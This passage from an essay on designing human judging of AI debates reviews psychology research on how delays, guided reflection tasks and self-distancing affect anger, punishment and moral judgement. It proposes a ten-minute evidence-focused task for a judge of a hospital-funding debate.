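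Ferguson and colleagues count eight earlier studies of time limits and delays in the ultimatum game, some of which found that longer delays increased acceptance while others found no effect. Their own experiment used much shorter waits. They showed 204 students 64 offers to split £10 and made them wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before answering each one. The length of the wait made no significant difference when the proposer kept £9, but longer waits led to more rejections when the proposer kept £6. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that people quickly forgive a slight unfairness and become less forgiving as they think about it.

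A separate set of punishment experiments also suggests that thinking can make people more punitive. In those experiments, time pressure reduced punishment and unguided deliberation increased it. A debater who makes a mildly unfair remark might therefore do better with a judge who votes quickly.

It is also unclear whether waiting works by reducing anger. A day after the unfair offer, Oechssler and colleagues' responders still reported more anger than people who had received an even split. The lottery and cash players were about equally angry, although only the lottery players had become significantly more willing to accept. *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) found that people who waited rejected fewer offers and felt more satisfied and less disappointed. But people who felt more satisfied were more likely to reject the offer, the opposite of what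 we would expect if waiting simply cooled people off. Delay had no effect in the paper's investment game, where players could repay someone's generosity.

### Does waiting improve reasoning?

A change in behaviour in an ultimatum game cannot show that people are thinking better, because the game, unlike the cognitive reflection test, has no right answer. The test's best-known question says that a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and that the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents. Of Oechssler and colleagues' participants, 53% got it right and 43% gave the common wrong answer of 10 cents.

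*Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin, 2024) gave six such questions to 598 people online. One group had 30 seconds for each question, another had to wait 60 seconds before answering each one, and a third answered at its own pace. The dilemma studies lack this comparison. The paper's regression implies that people answered about 36% of questions correctly under time pressure, 43% at their own pace and 49% after the forced delay.

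A gain of six points would be valuable in a debate, but the evidence for it is borderline. Comparing individual answers gives a p-value of 0.003, but that treats six answers from one person as if they came from six people. Bilancini and colleagues had also planned in advance to compare the number of correct answers per person, and that comparison gave a p-value of 0.06 for the delay. When they analyzed men and women separately, they found a gain only among men. They had not preregistered that split, so the result may not replicate.

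Hurrying people did not make them give the tempting answer more often, either. It mostly produced other wrong answers, such as a price for the ball that was neither the correct 5 cents nor the tempting 10. Time pressure seems to have confused people more than it made them rely on intuition. This is another reason to distrust experiments that compare only waiting with hurrying. In this experiment, about half of the 13-point gap between the waiting and hurried groups came from the deadline making the hurried group do worse. If moral dilemmas work similarly, much of the reported benefit of waiting would disappear for a judge who was never in a hurry.

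Unlike many debates, the test question also contains everything needed to find the price of the ball, so a minute's thought can uncover the mistake. A judge could use a minute to notice that the programme debater had added up the infection figures incorrectly, but could not work out whether the trial behind those figures was any good just by taking more time.

### Being wronged and reading about a wrong

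The ultimatum responder is angry about receiving an insulting offer. The debate judge is angry after reading that a hospital might let a five-year-old die, or that its manager took a bribe, but loses nothing personally. Researchers call the first case direct reciprocity, in which people repay someone for what that person did to them, and the second indirect reciprocity, in which people respond to something they only observed.

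Self-interest may explain much of why responders change their minds. Among Oechssler and colleagues' lottery players, 11 went from rejecting the unfair offer to accepting it, and nine of them said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. One wrote that the first rejection came from a desire to get back at the other player and that reason had then prevailed. A judge who is angry about Johnny has no lottery ticket to gain by voting for the programme, and may find no motive to reconsider in the same 24 hours.

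Capraro (2024) concludes in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, a later meta-analysis of the dual-process research, that intuition favours self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so puts themselves at risk. The self-protective impulses don't apply to someone reading a debate, so a delay may have less to restrain. But the readers of Landmann and Hess's story about the bank adviser got angry on behalf of strangers, and nobody knows whether such anger fades faster or slower than anger about one's own loss.

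Rejecting an offer may also be a considered decision to punish rather than an outburst. In one experiment, people played either the ordinary game or a version in which proposers kept their share even after a rejection. People rejected far fewer offers when doing so didn't hurt the proposer. If people reject offers mainly because they want the proposer to lose money, there is no particular reason to expect a wait to change their minds. The same applies to a debate judge who votes to punish a debater.

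It could help that the debaters are machines. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* notes that people reject far fewer unfair offers when they think a computer made them. A judge may also care less about punishing an AI debater than a human one. But that offers little protection in the hospital debate, where the transplant debater directs the judge's anger at the people who would let Johnny die.

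The Basel dilemmas resemble judging in one respect, because Suter and Hertwig reworded them so that students assessed somebody else's action instead of imagining themselves on the lifeboat. A closer match is a series of experiments in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Moral considerations swayed these decisions, including the person's blame for things unrelated to the rule. In two of the experiments, people who were made to wait stuck closer to the rule's literal wording than people under time pressure. A debate judge should likewise ignore blame that has no bearing on the question. Unfortunately, these two experiments again compared waiting with hurrying.

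### From thirty seconds to overnight

A 30-second wait is long enough to change what people do, although not always for the better. Capraro's 2019 review describes two experiments in which one player could earn more by lying to another. Players who had to wait 30 seconds were less honest than those who had only five. The Basel students who deliberated freely needed only about 12 seconds, which is the best argument for such a short pause. But they were answering a question about a short story, and they stopped when they were ready. A judge who has just spent half an hour on a debate has probably already deliberated for that long. A short pause might still prevent an accidental or impulsive click, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce outrage.

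The closest evidence on a two-minute wait comes from another experiment in Capraro's review, in which three minutes of contemplation made people more honest than having no time limit. This comparison is more useful than the Basel one because the other group was not in a hurry, but lying for money is very different from judging an argument. One experiment on moral reasoning used a wait of exactly two minutes as a comparison for people who spent that time thinking of arguments. The 60-second delay in the cognitive reflection test suggests that a minute or two might also help a judge catch an arithmetic mistake. However, that experiment imposed the wait before every question, while a debate designer would probably impose it once, after a transcript containing dozens of claims.

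A ten-minute delay has the largest reported effect on a decision that anger influences, but that result comes from a few dozen responders who stood to gain money by calming down and who spent the delay filling in a questionnaire. To reproduce those conditions, a designer would take the debate away and give the judge an unrelated task. Leaving the judge alone with the transcript for ten minutes would be a different treatment, because inflammatory words such as "monstrous" would still be on the screen.

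An overnight wait was tested in a bigger study but had a smaller effect, roughly five percentage points before allowing for the effect of being asked twice. Capraro also reports an experiment in which a full day of reflection made no difference to cheating. Judges could forget details of the evidence overnight, and they might remember that a child was going to die for longer than they remember the infection rate. An overnight wait is also the most expensive, so a tester has little reason to start with it.

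I would test a ten-minute wait first, since it has the best chance of producing an effect large enough to detect. The test needs one group that waits with the transcript, one that waits with an unrelated task, and one that votes whenever it is ready.

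## What a judge should think about during the wait

Studies of time alone cannot show what people thought about while they waited, which may be one reason their pooled effects are so small. In guided deliberation, the designer makes the judge wait and tells them what to think about. Experiments on punishment and moral dilemmas suggest that what the judge is told to think about can matter more than the length of the wait.

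### Thirty seconds to think about punishment

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the other player lost 10. Participants played 20 rounds, each with a new partner shown in a photograph. The partners were really computer programs, and half of them defected.

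After each round, participants could pay to punish their partner. Each cent they spent cost the partner ten cents. They would not meet that partner again, so punishing brought them no obvious financial benefit.

Some people punish defectors, and some punish almost anyone. Philippsen and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two tendencies. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

1. When both players cooperate, the partner has done nothing to deserve punishment. If participants still punish in 10% of these rounds, the model treats that 10% as their punishment bias, a general readiness to punish.
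2. The model assumes that the same bias is present in all other rounds.
3. Suppose that participants who cooperated punish 64% of the partners who defected on them. Bias alone would have produced some of that punishment.
4. The probability of punishing specifically because of the defection is then (0.64 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 0.60. Philippsen and colleagues call this moral punishment, although the motive may be plain revenge.

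The model also estimates hypocritical punishment, when a defector punishes another defector, and antisocial punishment, when a defector punishes a cooperator.

The first experiment tested time pressure on 206 people. Some had five seconds for each decision, while the others had no limit and were encouraged to think carefully. Time pressure made moral punishment less likely (p < 0.001), but it made antisocial punishment more likely and increased the punishment bias. The hurried participants were less selective about whom they punished, which would be a fault in a debate judge.

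In the second experiment, with 508 people, half could punish immediately and half had to wait 30 seconds while they deliberated. Both moral punishment (p < 0.001) and hypocritical punishment (p = 0.011) were more likely after the wait, but the punishment bias did not change.

The screen gave participants plenty of guidance during this deliberation, although Philippsen and colleagues call it unguided because participants could weigh whatever considerations they liked. The screen showed the partner's face, what the partner had just done and a disabled set of punishment options, with an instruction to think about whether and how to punish. A debate designer could easily create the same conditions by accident, by greying out the voting buttons and leaving the angriest speech on the screen.

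The third experiment made all 527 participants wait 30 seconds and varied only what they thought about. One group considered whether punishing would be profitable and how it would affect their own balance. The other considered how fair the partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment. Moral punishment was less likely in the group that thought about self-interest (p < 0.001).

No group waited without either instruction, so thinking about fairness may have increased punishment, thinking about self-interest may have reduced it, or both. Distracting people from an offence doesn't necessarily make them fairer, since the self-interest group cooperated less than the fairness group and was also more likely to punish partners who had cooperated.

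### How much weight the punishment results can bear

The increase in punishment after the 30-second wait has another possible explanation. People in the waiting group cooperated less often, even though they made that decision before the wait. The model measures moral punishment only in rounds where the participant cooperated, so those who still cooperated may have been stricter to begin with. This doesn't explain the third experiment, where the self-interest group also cooperated less but was less likely to punish defectors.

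The p-values are probably too low as well. The published effect sizes imply that the tests treated the 10,160 rounds in the second experiment as independent, although each person played 20 of them and someone who punishes one defector is likely to punish the next. If this clustering made the variance four times as large, the main result of each experiment would not be significant. Philippsen and colleagues did not preregister the study either, although the three results are consistent with one another.

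The participants in Philippsen and colleagues' experiments had also lost money to the people they punished. The researchers suggest repeating the experiments with punishers who only observe, which would be much closer to a debate judge's position.

These results seem to conflict with those of Grimm and Mengel, whose responders accepted insulting offers far more often after about ten minutes. But those responders spent the delay on a questionnaire, while Philippsen and colleagues' participants spent it looking at the offender and thinking about punishment. Perhaps a wait reduces anger when it distracts people from the offence and strengthens it when it keeps them thinking about the offence. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different games and very different delays.

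### Two minutes with a good argument

Besides deciding whether to punish someone, a judge has to recognise the better argument, even when it defends something that makes them angry. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) tested whether time to reflect helps with this.

The 142 participants read about Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother who have sex once while travelling together. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, never repeat it and keep it secret. The story is designed to provoke condemnation while removing the usual practical reasons for it.

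Participants then read one of two arguments defending the siblings. The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent the birth of unhealthy children. Julie and Mark could not have conceived a child, so disgust was not enough to show that they had done wrong. The weak argument was that sex expresses love, so the world would contain more love if more siblings had sex. Participants rated the siblings' behaviour immediately or after two minutes.

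The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had the two-minute delay. A debate designer would want a delay to have this effect, because it reflects better discernment and not just more tolerance.

The result did not replicate. Herec and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment in two preregistered studies of 347 and 717 Czech students. A Czech report on the smaller study, *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování* by Sýkora, Herec and colleagues, gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Without a wait, ratings averaged 2.52 after the strong argument and 2.37 after the weak one, a gap of 0.15. With a two-minute wait, they averaged 2.37 and 2.23, a gap of 0.14. In the larger study, the strong argument had a very small advantage,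 but waiting again made no difference to it.

The Czech students might have been harder to persuade. Sýkora and colleagues note that the students judged the siblings much more harshly than the original participants had, and 35% chose the lowest rating. The students also answered on their phones in a lecture hall, where some may have worried about appearing to approve of incest. Herec and colleagues conclude that the effect either does not exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

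Neither possibility is encouraging for debate. An outraged judge is probably more like the Czech students than like the milder participants in the original study. The students who gave the lowest ratings also had plenty of room to raise them, but a strong argument and two minutes to consider it made no noticeable difference.

### Puzzles as a warm-up

Another easy way to fill a wait is to give the judge a few reasoning puzzles, in the hope that careful thinking will carry over to the verdict. In their other experiment, Paxton and colleagues had some participants take the cognitive reflection test (which includes the bat-and-ball problem) before rating dilemmas like the lifeboat one on a seven-point scale, and others take it afterwards.

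*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with 160 people and collects earlier results, including failed replications by Attie and Knobe and by Fereday. Higher ratings mean greater acceptance of the killing.

| Experiment | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues (2012) | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.05 |
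| Attie and Knobe (2017) | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.24 |
| Fereday (2019) | 3.54 | 3.66 | 0.72 |
| Pereira (2024) | 2.74 | 2.96 | 0.26 |

Many of Fereday's participants already knew the original puzzles, so Pereira tried to give the effect a better chance by using mostly new ones and recruiting people from a different website. The difference still went slightly in the wrong direction. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and no successful ones, though these probably include some of the same experiments.

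The one successful replication that Pereira reports used a different dilemma, Sophie's Choice, and its statistics imply a sample of only 17 people, too few to outweigh the failures. There is little reason to give judges puzzles, which would also take their attention away from the debate.

Reflection may affect judgments about some moral questions more than others. Researchers ran five studies on subjects beyond the usual sacrificial dilemmas, including harmless violations, which are acts like Julie and Mark's that offend people without hurting anyone. They limited some participants' time or attention and used puzzles or direct instructions to encourage others to reflect. Overall, the results strongly supported the idea that reflection makes people more tolerant of harmless violations, but only partly supported a similar effect on duties to help others.

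In the hospital debate, a harmless violation might be a tasteless joke that the infection-control manager once made in a private email. The joke would not be evidence of whether the programme worked, and a judge who reflected might find it easier to ignore. Johnny's death is a real harm, so the same reflection may not help with it.

Even for harmless violations, the evidence is inconsistent. The Czech students who waited two minutes were, if anything, slightly less tolerant of Julie and Mark. Such failures may occur because pauses and puzzles don't reliably make people reflect. Sýkora and colleagues suspect their students may have kept their first reaction throughout the wait, and recommend asking people to justify their answers.

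### What happens when people look for reasons

Asking judges for a justification seems likely to make them think. *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) tested something close to this in three experiments with 917 people. Some participants had to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and knew they would have to explain themselves at the end. Others had to trust their gut reactions and did not have to explain their answers.

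Everyone read 48 short stories and said whether the action in each was acceptable. The stories came from 12 scenarios, each in four versions. The versions differed in whether a moral norm prohibited or required the action, and in whether the benefits of acting were greater or smaller than the costs.

The four versions separate motives that an ordinary dilemma mixes. Someone who refuses to throw a passenger off the lifeboat may be following the rule against killing, giving little weight to the lives saved, or simply preferring to do nothing. Ng and colleagues measured sensitivity to norms by how much people's answers depended on whether the norm prohibited or required the action, and sensitivity to consequences by how much they depended on the balance of benefits and costs. They estimated a general preference for inaction separately.

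Their largest experiment, which they preregistered, included a third group that had to pause and think about their gut reactions. The table shows how many of the 12 stories of each kind people found acceptable, on average.

| Version of the story | Trusted gut reaction | Thought about gut reaction | Thought about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm prohibits action, benefits greater | 4.68 | 4.78 | 4.20 |
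| Norm prohibits action, costs greater | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Norm requires action, benefits greater | 10.13 | 9.95 | 10.28 |
| Norm requires action, costs greater | 6.84 | 6.73 | 7.12 |

People who thought about reasons accepted fewer prohibited actions and more required ones. They were significantly more sensitive to norms than either other group, but the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity to consequences. In the other two experiments, people who thought about reasons were also more sensitive to norms. In one of these, they were more sensitive to consequences too, but that difference disappeared when Ng and colleagues combined all three experiments.

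The effect is small in practice. The differences in the table add up to a net 1.2 to 1.6 answers out of 48 changed by thinking about reasons. The effect became much smaller, but did not vanish, when Ng and colleagues removed five scenarios with possible design problems.

Still, it is good evidence that what people think about can affect their answers even when they spend the same amount of time. All three groups spent about 22 minutes on the stories, but only the group that looked for reasons answered differently. The people who thought about their gut reactions answered much like those who simply trusted them.

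The effect may instead have come from expecting to explain those reasons. The people who thought about reasons were also the only ones who expected to justify themselves, and Ng and colleagues did not measure what anyone thought about. They suggest that people may have moved towards answers others would approve of, since those who follow moral norms tend to make a better impression than those who maximise benefits.

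That would be a problem in the hospital debate. In these stories, greater sensitivity to norms meant more support for actions that prevent an immediate harm, and the most immediate harm in the debate is Johnny's death. A judge preparing to justify a verdict may find it easier to defend saving a named child than preventing infections in patients nobody can identify. An instruction to "give reasons for your verdict" could therefore help the transplant debater without making the judge more responsive to the number of lives at stake.

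The timing of the judge's task may matter too. Ng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose an answer to a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for or against it. Participants rarely changed their minds, even when the reasons opposed their choice. A designer should therefore give the judge a task before asking for any verdict, even a provisional one.

### A task for the hospital judge

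An empty wait could harden a verdict, particularly if the judge spends it thinking about who deserves to lose. The wait should therefore come with a task, and the task should direct the judge to the evidence. For the hospital debate, the software could hide the speeches and voting buttons for ten minutes and show these instructions:

1. Write down the question you have to answer, in one sentence.
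2. Choose the disputed factual claim that matters most to the answer, and write it down.
3. Open the passages in which the debaters discuss that claim. Write down the best evidence from each side and the other side's best reply to it.
4. For each of the two answers, write down one fact that would count strongly against it.
5. When the voting buttons appear, vote for the debater whose answer has the better support.

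A judge might choose the claim that the programme would prevent eight deaths a year. The programme debater took that figure from a trial, and the transplant debater replied that the trial hospital had far more infections to begin with. The judge would then look for the programme debater's response. For the fourth step, the judge might write that a much lower infection rate at this hospital would count against the programme, and that a poor chance of survival would count against the transplant.

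Under these instructions, the judge treats both sides alike and considers the evidence before having a verdict to defend. The instructions leave out whether either debater was fair or deserves punishment, because those questions resemble the ones Philippsen and colleagues gave their fairness group. Having the judge choose one important claim also fits the rule that a debater can win by refuting a single point.

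Hiding the speeches keeps the word "monstrous" off the screen for most of the wait, but the judge must be able to open any passage. If the manager took a bribe from the equipment company, that might be a reason to doubt the infection figures, and the judge should be free to choose the bribe as the important claim.

In this task, an angry judge could choose a claim that favours the side they already prefer, or pick a minor one and ignore the rest of the debate. The task also cannot settle how to compare Johnny's life with the lives of future patients once the facts are clear. That needs a different task, such as writing a list of costs and benefits.

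None of the experiments tested this task, but Paxton and colleagues' design would be a good way to test it. A tester could write a strong and a weak version of the programme debater's reply about the trial, and show each judge one. Half of the judges would then do the task for ten minutes, while the other half filled in an unrelated questionnaire for the same time. If the task improves judgement, the strong reply should have a bigger advantage over the weak one among the judges who did the task.

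Suppose the programme debater wins 70% of the time with the strong reply and 50% with the weak one after the questionnaire, and 75% and 45% after the task. The gap has then grown from 20 points to 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point increase, the tester would need (2.8 ÷ 0.10)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.55), or about 700 judges in each of the four groups.

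## Asking judges to view their own reaction from outside

Self-distancing is aimed at the judge's anger, whereas the ten-minute task for the hospital judge only directs attention to the evidence. It takes a few minutes and seems to calm people slightly. It is much less clear whether it improves their verdicts, partly because psychologists developed it for people's own troubles, and the judge is angry about somebody else's.

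### Picturing yourself and using your own name

Powers and LaBar (2019) describe distancing as mentally taking a new perspective on something to change how close and how upsetting it feels. For example, someone hurt by a colleague's criticism might imagine how a neutral observer would see the incident.

Self-distancing can be visual or verbal. In the visual form, people picture an event as a fly on the wall would see it, with themselves in the scene. In the verbal form, called distanced self-talk, they refer to themselves by name or as "you", "he" or "she".

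Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, used both forms in a diary study. Participants recalled an event from their day by picturing themselves in it and asking about themselves, "Why is he/she feeling or behaving this way?" They then wrote down their thoughts, using their own name as much as possible, so someone called Chris might write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". A comparison group followed the same steps using "I".

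A single question may be enough to help judges view their own reaction from outside. In *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control*, Moser, Dougherty and colleagues (2017) showed people unpleasant photographs and had them silently ask what they were feeling, using either "I" or their own name. They reason that we use names almost entirely for other people. Using our own name should therefore make us think about ourselves as we would about someone else, and most of us find it easier to be calm about someone else's feelings.

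Researchers tested 29 students by measuring the late positive potential, an electrical brain response that grows when a picture is emotionally arousing. When the students referred to themselves as "I", the response was larger for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. When they used their own names, it was about the same for both. The difference appeared between one and six seconds after the picture was shown. Another brain response, which tracks the effort of preparing to control an emotion, did not increase when students used their names, so the technique may take little effort.

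In a second experiment, 50 people recalled painful memories in a brain scanner. They rated their distress at 3.24 out of 5 when they used their own names and 3.82 when they used "I". Each person did both, so some may have guessed which rating the researchers hoped for. The brain responses are harder to explain that way, and they have replicated. *An event-related potential investigation of distanced self-talk* (2022) assigned 67 people to distanced self-talk or to a better-known method called detached reappraisal. Distanced self-talk again reduced the brain response to unpleasant pictures. Detached reappraisal did not, although it had in earlier research, so the experiment could not show which method works better.

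There is less support for the popular claim that people who distance themselves from an event replay it less and reinterpret it more. *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* tested this with about 380 people. Those who distanced themselves felt further from the event (d = 0.50, where d is closely related to Hedges' g), but they reported replaying it slightly more than the others did and reinterpreting it no more. A debate designer would not want a judge to spend the time set aside for self-distancing replaying the word "monstrous".

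### How much calmer people become

A meta-analysis of 102 effects from 48 studies found that self-distancing reduced emotional responses by a Hedges' g of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.36. If people's ratings of how upset they are follow a bell curve, we can translate that into a share of people:

1. Without distancing, half of people are less upset than their group's average.
2. Distancing lowers everyone's rating by 0.26 standard deviations, on average.
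3. About 60% of distanced people are then less upset than the average undistanced person.

The ends of the interval give 56% and 64%. Put another way, a randomly chosen distanced person would be calmer than a randomly chosen undistanced person about 57% of the time. A judge who was furious about Johnny would probably still be angry after distancing.

Self-distancing had a stronger effect when people combined the visual and verbal forms than when they only pictured the event or only changed their pronouns. In the studies that combined both forms, people wrote or talked about their thoughts. A one-line reminder to "think of yourself by name" will therefore probably help judges less than a short writing exercise.

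Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults*, pooled 25 experiments with 2,397 people who reflected on a stressful event from their past. They found a smaller advantage for distancing (g = 0.19, interval 0.05 to 0.33), but were unsure of the benefit because they had concerns about the quality of the experiments.

The technique seems to work even when feelings are strong. *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation* reports two high-powered experiments in which people thought about negative events in their past or future. Distanced self-talk reduced their emotional reactions to events of varying intensity, including among emotionally vulnerable people. These results are encouraging for using the technique on outrage, although the events were all from the participants' own lives.

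*Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes* cites an earlier finding that distancing in the heat of the moment reduced angry feelings, aggressive thoughts and aggressive behaviour. But distancing doesn't help with every unpleasant experience. In *Pain From a Distance*, Gunnarsson and Agerström (2024) exposed 292 people to painful cold, had some of them talk to themselves in the third person during it, and found few significant differences between the groups.

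### Blaming the author of an assigned essay

*Self-Distancing and Human Reflection*, a doctoral dissertation (Bremner, 2013), examines whether distancing reduces the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what people do by their character or beliefs when their situation explains it better. Among experiments that measured judgement instead of mood, the one closest to a debate judge's task is in this dissertation.

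A judge has many chances to make this mistake in a debate. The judge may think the programme debater is heartless for arguing against Johnny's transplant, even if it is only arguing the side it was assigned. The judge may also think the hospital manager is callous, even though any manager with that budget would have to refuse somebody.

Bremner's 137 online participants read an essay supporting Barack Obama and learned that its author had been told to support him. Some then wrote for a few minutes about their thoughts and feelings towards the author, referring to themselves by name and as "he" or "she". Others wrote using "I", wrote without any instruction about pronouns, or did not write. All participants then rated the author's real attitude from −4 (anti-Obama) to 4 (pro-Obama).

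| Group | Average rating of the author's attitude |
|---|---|
| Wrote using own name | 1.63 |
| Wrote with no pronoun instruction | 2.35 |
| Wrote using "I" | 2.96 |
| Did not write | 3.07 |

People who used their own names inferred less from the essay than the other three groups combined. Bremner reports a very large effect (d = 1.07), but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 0.7. The effect was much smaller (0.29) in a second experiment that started with 549 people, and Bremner considers that figure closer to the truth. Using "you" worked about as well as using "he" or "she".

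For a designer deciding whether to add third-person wording, the most useful comparison is between people told to write in the third person and people given no pronoun instruction. In the first experiment, these groups differed by 0.72 points, which could be due to chance with about 25 people in each group. The second experiment had no group without a pronoun instruction, so it could not test this difference.

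Lower ratings were also not necessarily more accurate. Every participant read an essay whose writer had been assigned a side, and some such writers really do support Obama. Bremner would have needed a second essay, whose writer had chosen the side freely, to tell whether distancing improved discernment or only made people more reluctant to draw conclusions.

### Wiser reasoning without a right answer

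Other research measures what psychologists call wise reasoning, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, looking for compromise and recognising that events could turn out in several ways. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon’s Paradox*, asked 120 students to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Students who thought about their own partner using "I" reasoned less wisely than those who considered their friend's problem. Most of this gap disappeared when students thought about their own partner using their own name instead of "I". A later experiment with 469 adults, about betrayal by a friend or relative, had similar results.

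Practice may help too. In Grossmann and colleagues' diary study, 149 people signed up to write about their day for four weeks. Those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about a new conflict afterwards, and a one-week version replicated the effect. Such practice could help regular judges, but perhaps not someone who judges a single debate.

A debate judge would benefit from remembering how little they know about infection control. Looking for a compromise would be less useful, since the judge has to name one winner. Scores for wise reasoning also don't measure accuracy. Raters scored the diary writers on whether they mentioned such themes, and nobody could check whether the writers' view of the quarrel was correct.

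Earlier work by Kross and Grossmann is a little closer to debate. According to Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues (2022) in *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest*, it linked distanced reflection to less extreme political views and more willingness to join a bipartisan discussion group. Taking a less extreme view would help a judge who had overreacted, but it would make a judge less accurate if they had correctly decided that one side was badly wrong.

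### Telling the police and keeping the money

Distancing can make people harder on wrongdoers. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies of 2,847 people, who consistently expected to protect friends and relatives who had done something immoral. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, co-author Walter Sowden gives the example of a police officer asking whether you saw your best friend steal a phone. People who thought about such a situation using their own name were more willing to tell the truth. As Warren points out, they were predicting what they would do, and might behave differently with a real officer and a real friend.

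The participants already knew that the friend had done wrong. According to Sowden, they expected to lie because they thought it was best for both themselves and the friend. Distancing seems to have weakened their loyalty to the friend, which increased their support for punishment. A judge who has never met the hospital manager has no such loyalty for distancing to weaken.

Judges also differ in how much loyalty there is to weaken. In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, Baldwin, Berg and colleagues asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to lie to the police about a crime. Americans' ratings were 1.06 points higher for someone close to them than for someone distant, compared with a difference of 0.41 points among Japanese participants.

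Gainsburg and colleagues tested whether distancing makes people fairer when fairness costs them money. In three experiments with 774 people, each participant chose how much of a sum, usually $10, to share with a stranger who had no say. People who asked themselves "What should I do?" kept 67.8% of the money on average, and those who used their own name in the question kept 73.0% (d = 0.20). The difference was significant in two experiments and close to zero in the largest.

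In the third experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts, and those who used their own names wrote less about moral principles such as fairness. This difference statistically accounted for about 37% of the effect. A judge has no money to divide, but thinking less about right and wrong could still be a problem. If the hospital's manager took a bribe from the equipment company, a distanced judge might pay too little attention to the bribe.

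The result calls for caution because Gainsburg and colleagues excluded 61 of the 296 people in that experiment for not writing in the third person as instructed. All 61 were in the distanced group, so if the groups started out equal in size, about two in five of that group were excluded. Those who remained may have been more careful or more interested in money than those who were excluded.

Gainsburg and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which distancing made people contribute *more* to a shared fund that could benefit everyone, including themselves. They suggest that distancing helps people do whatever serves them best in a given situation. If so, its effect on a judge would depend on the judge's goal, and a judge who wanted to punish a debater might do it more deliberately.

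Most of these results also come from one network of researchers. Ethan Kross, who helped develop the technique, co-wrote the studies of infidelity, immoral friends and divided money, and chaired Bremner's dissertation committee. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes replications by unconnected teams especially valuable.

### Nineteen failed replications

Some claims about distancing depend on construal level theory, which proposes that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely, socially distant, or far away in time or space. For example, we might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before, we think about what to wear and how to get there.

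The theory has not held up well. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies, with samples 2.5 times the original size and 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory's central claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time had an effect of d = 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55. Social distance seemed to make people think *less* abstractly, but that effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how pleasant the answer options sounded.

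In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, supporters of the theory reply that the study by Calderon and colleagues included many inattentive participants and created distance in weak or confusing ways. They also report a new replication in which distance in time did matter. Even if they are right about that study, their criticisms don't explain the 19 failures in the audit.

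The theory's failure most damages claims about moral principles. Mårtensson's *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* explains that the theory treats principles and values as abstract, so distance should make people rely on them more. In the hospital debate, a distanced judge might then care more about a principle such as "never trade a life for money" and less about the details of the infection trial. A designer has little reason to expect this without better evidence for the theory.

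The calming effect does not depend on the theory, because researchers measured people's emotions directly. Abstract thinking seems to contribute little to the effect. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* pooled studies of many kinds of distance and found that distance reduced basic emotions (g = 0.64) more than abstract thinking did (g = 0.2). *Emotional Appraisal, Psychological Distance and Construal Level* (2023) likewise argues that distance and abstraction are partly separate and can affect emotion differently.

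Bremner's result can also be explained without the theory, and fits it somewhat awkwardly. As Calderon and colleagues explain, the theory attributes the correspondence bias to thinking about other people more abstractly than about ourselves, which suggests that more distance should make the bias worse. But Bremner's participants distanced themselves from their own thoughts, not from the author, so the result doesn't directly conflict with the theory.

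Grossmann and colleagues measured the gains in wise reasoning without relying on the theory, but explained them partly by saying that distance helps people see the bigger picture. The gains could be real even if that explanation is wrong.

### The judge is already an outsider

People who distance themselves from their own troubles try to think about them as an outsider would, but a debate judge is already an outsider. In Grossmann and Kross's research, students who thought about a friend's unfaithful partner reasoned better than those who thought about their own, even without distancing. Distancing mostly helped the second group catch up.

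Grossmann and Kross also tested whether outsiders gain from extra distance. Some people thought about their friend's situation using "I", as if they were the friend, and others used the friend's name. This made no difference among the 120 students. In the larger experiment, people who used the friend's name reasoned more wisely, but the difference was significant only among adults aged 20 to 40.

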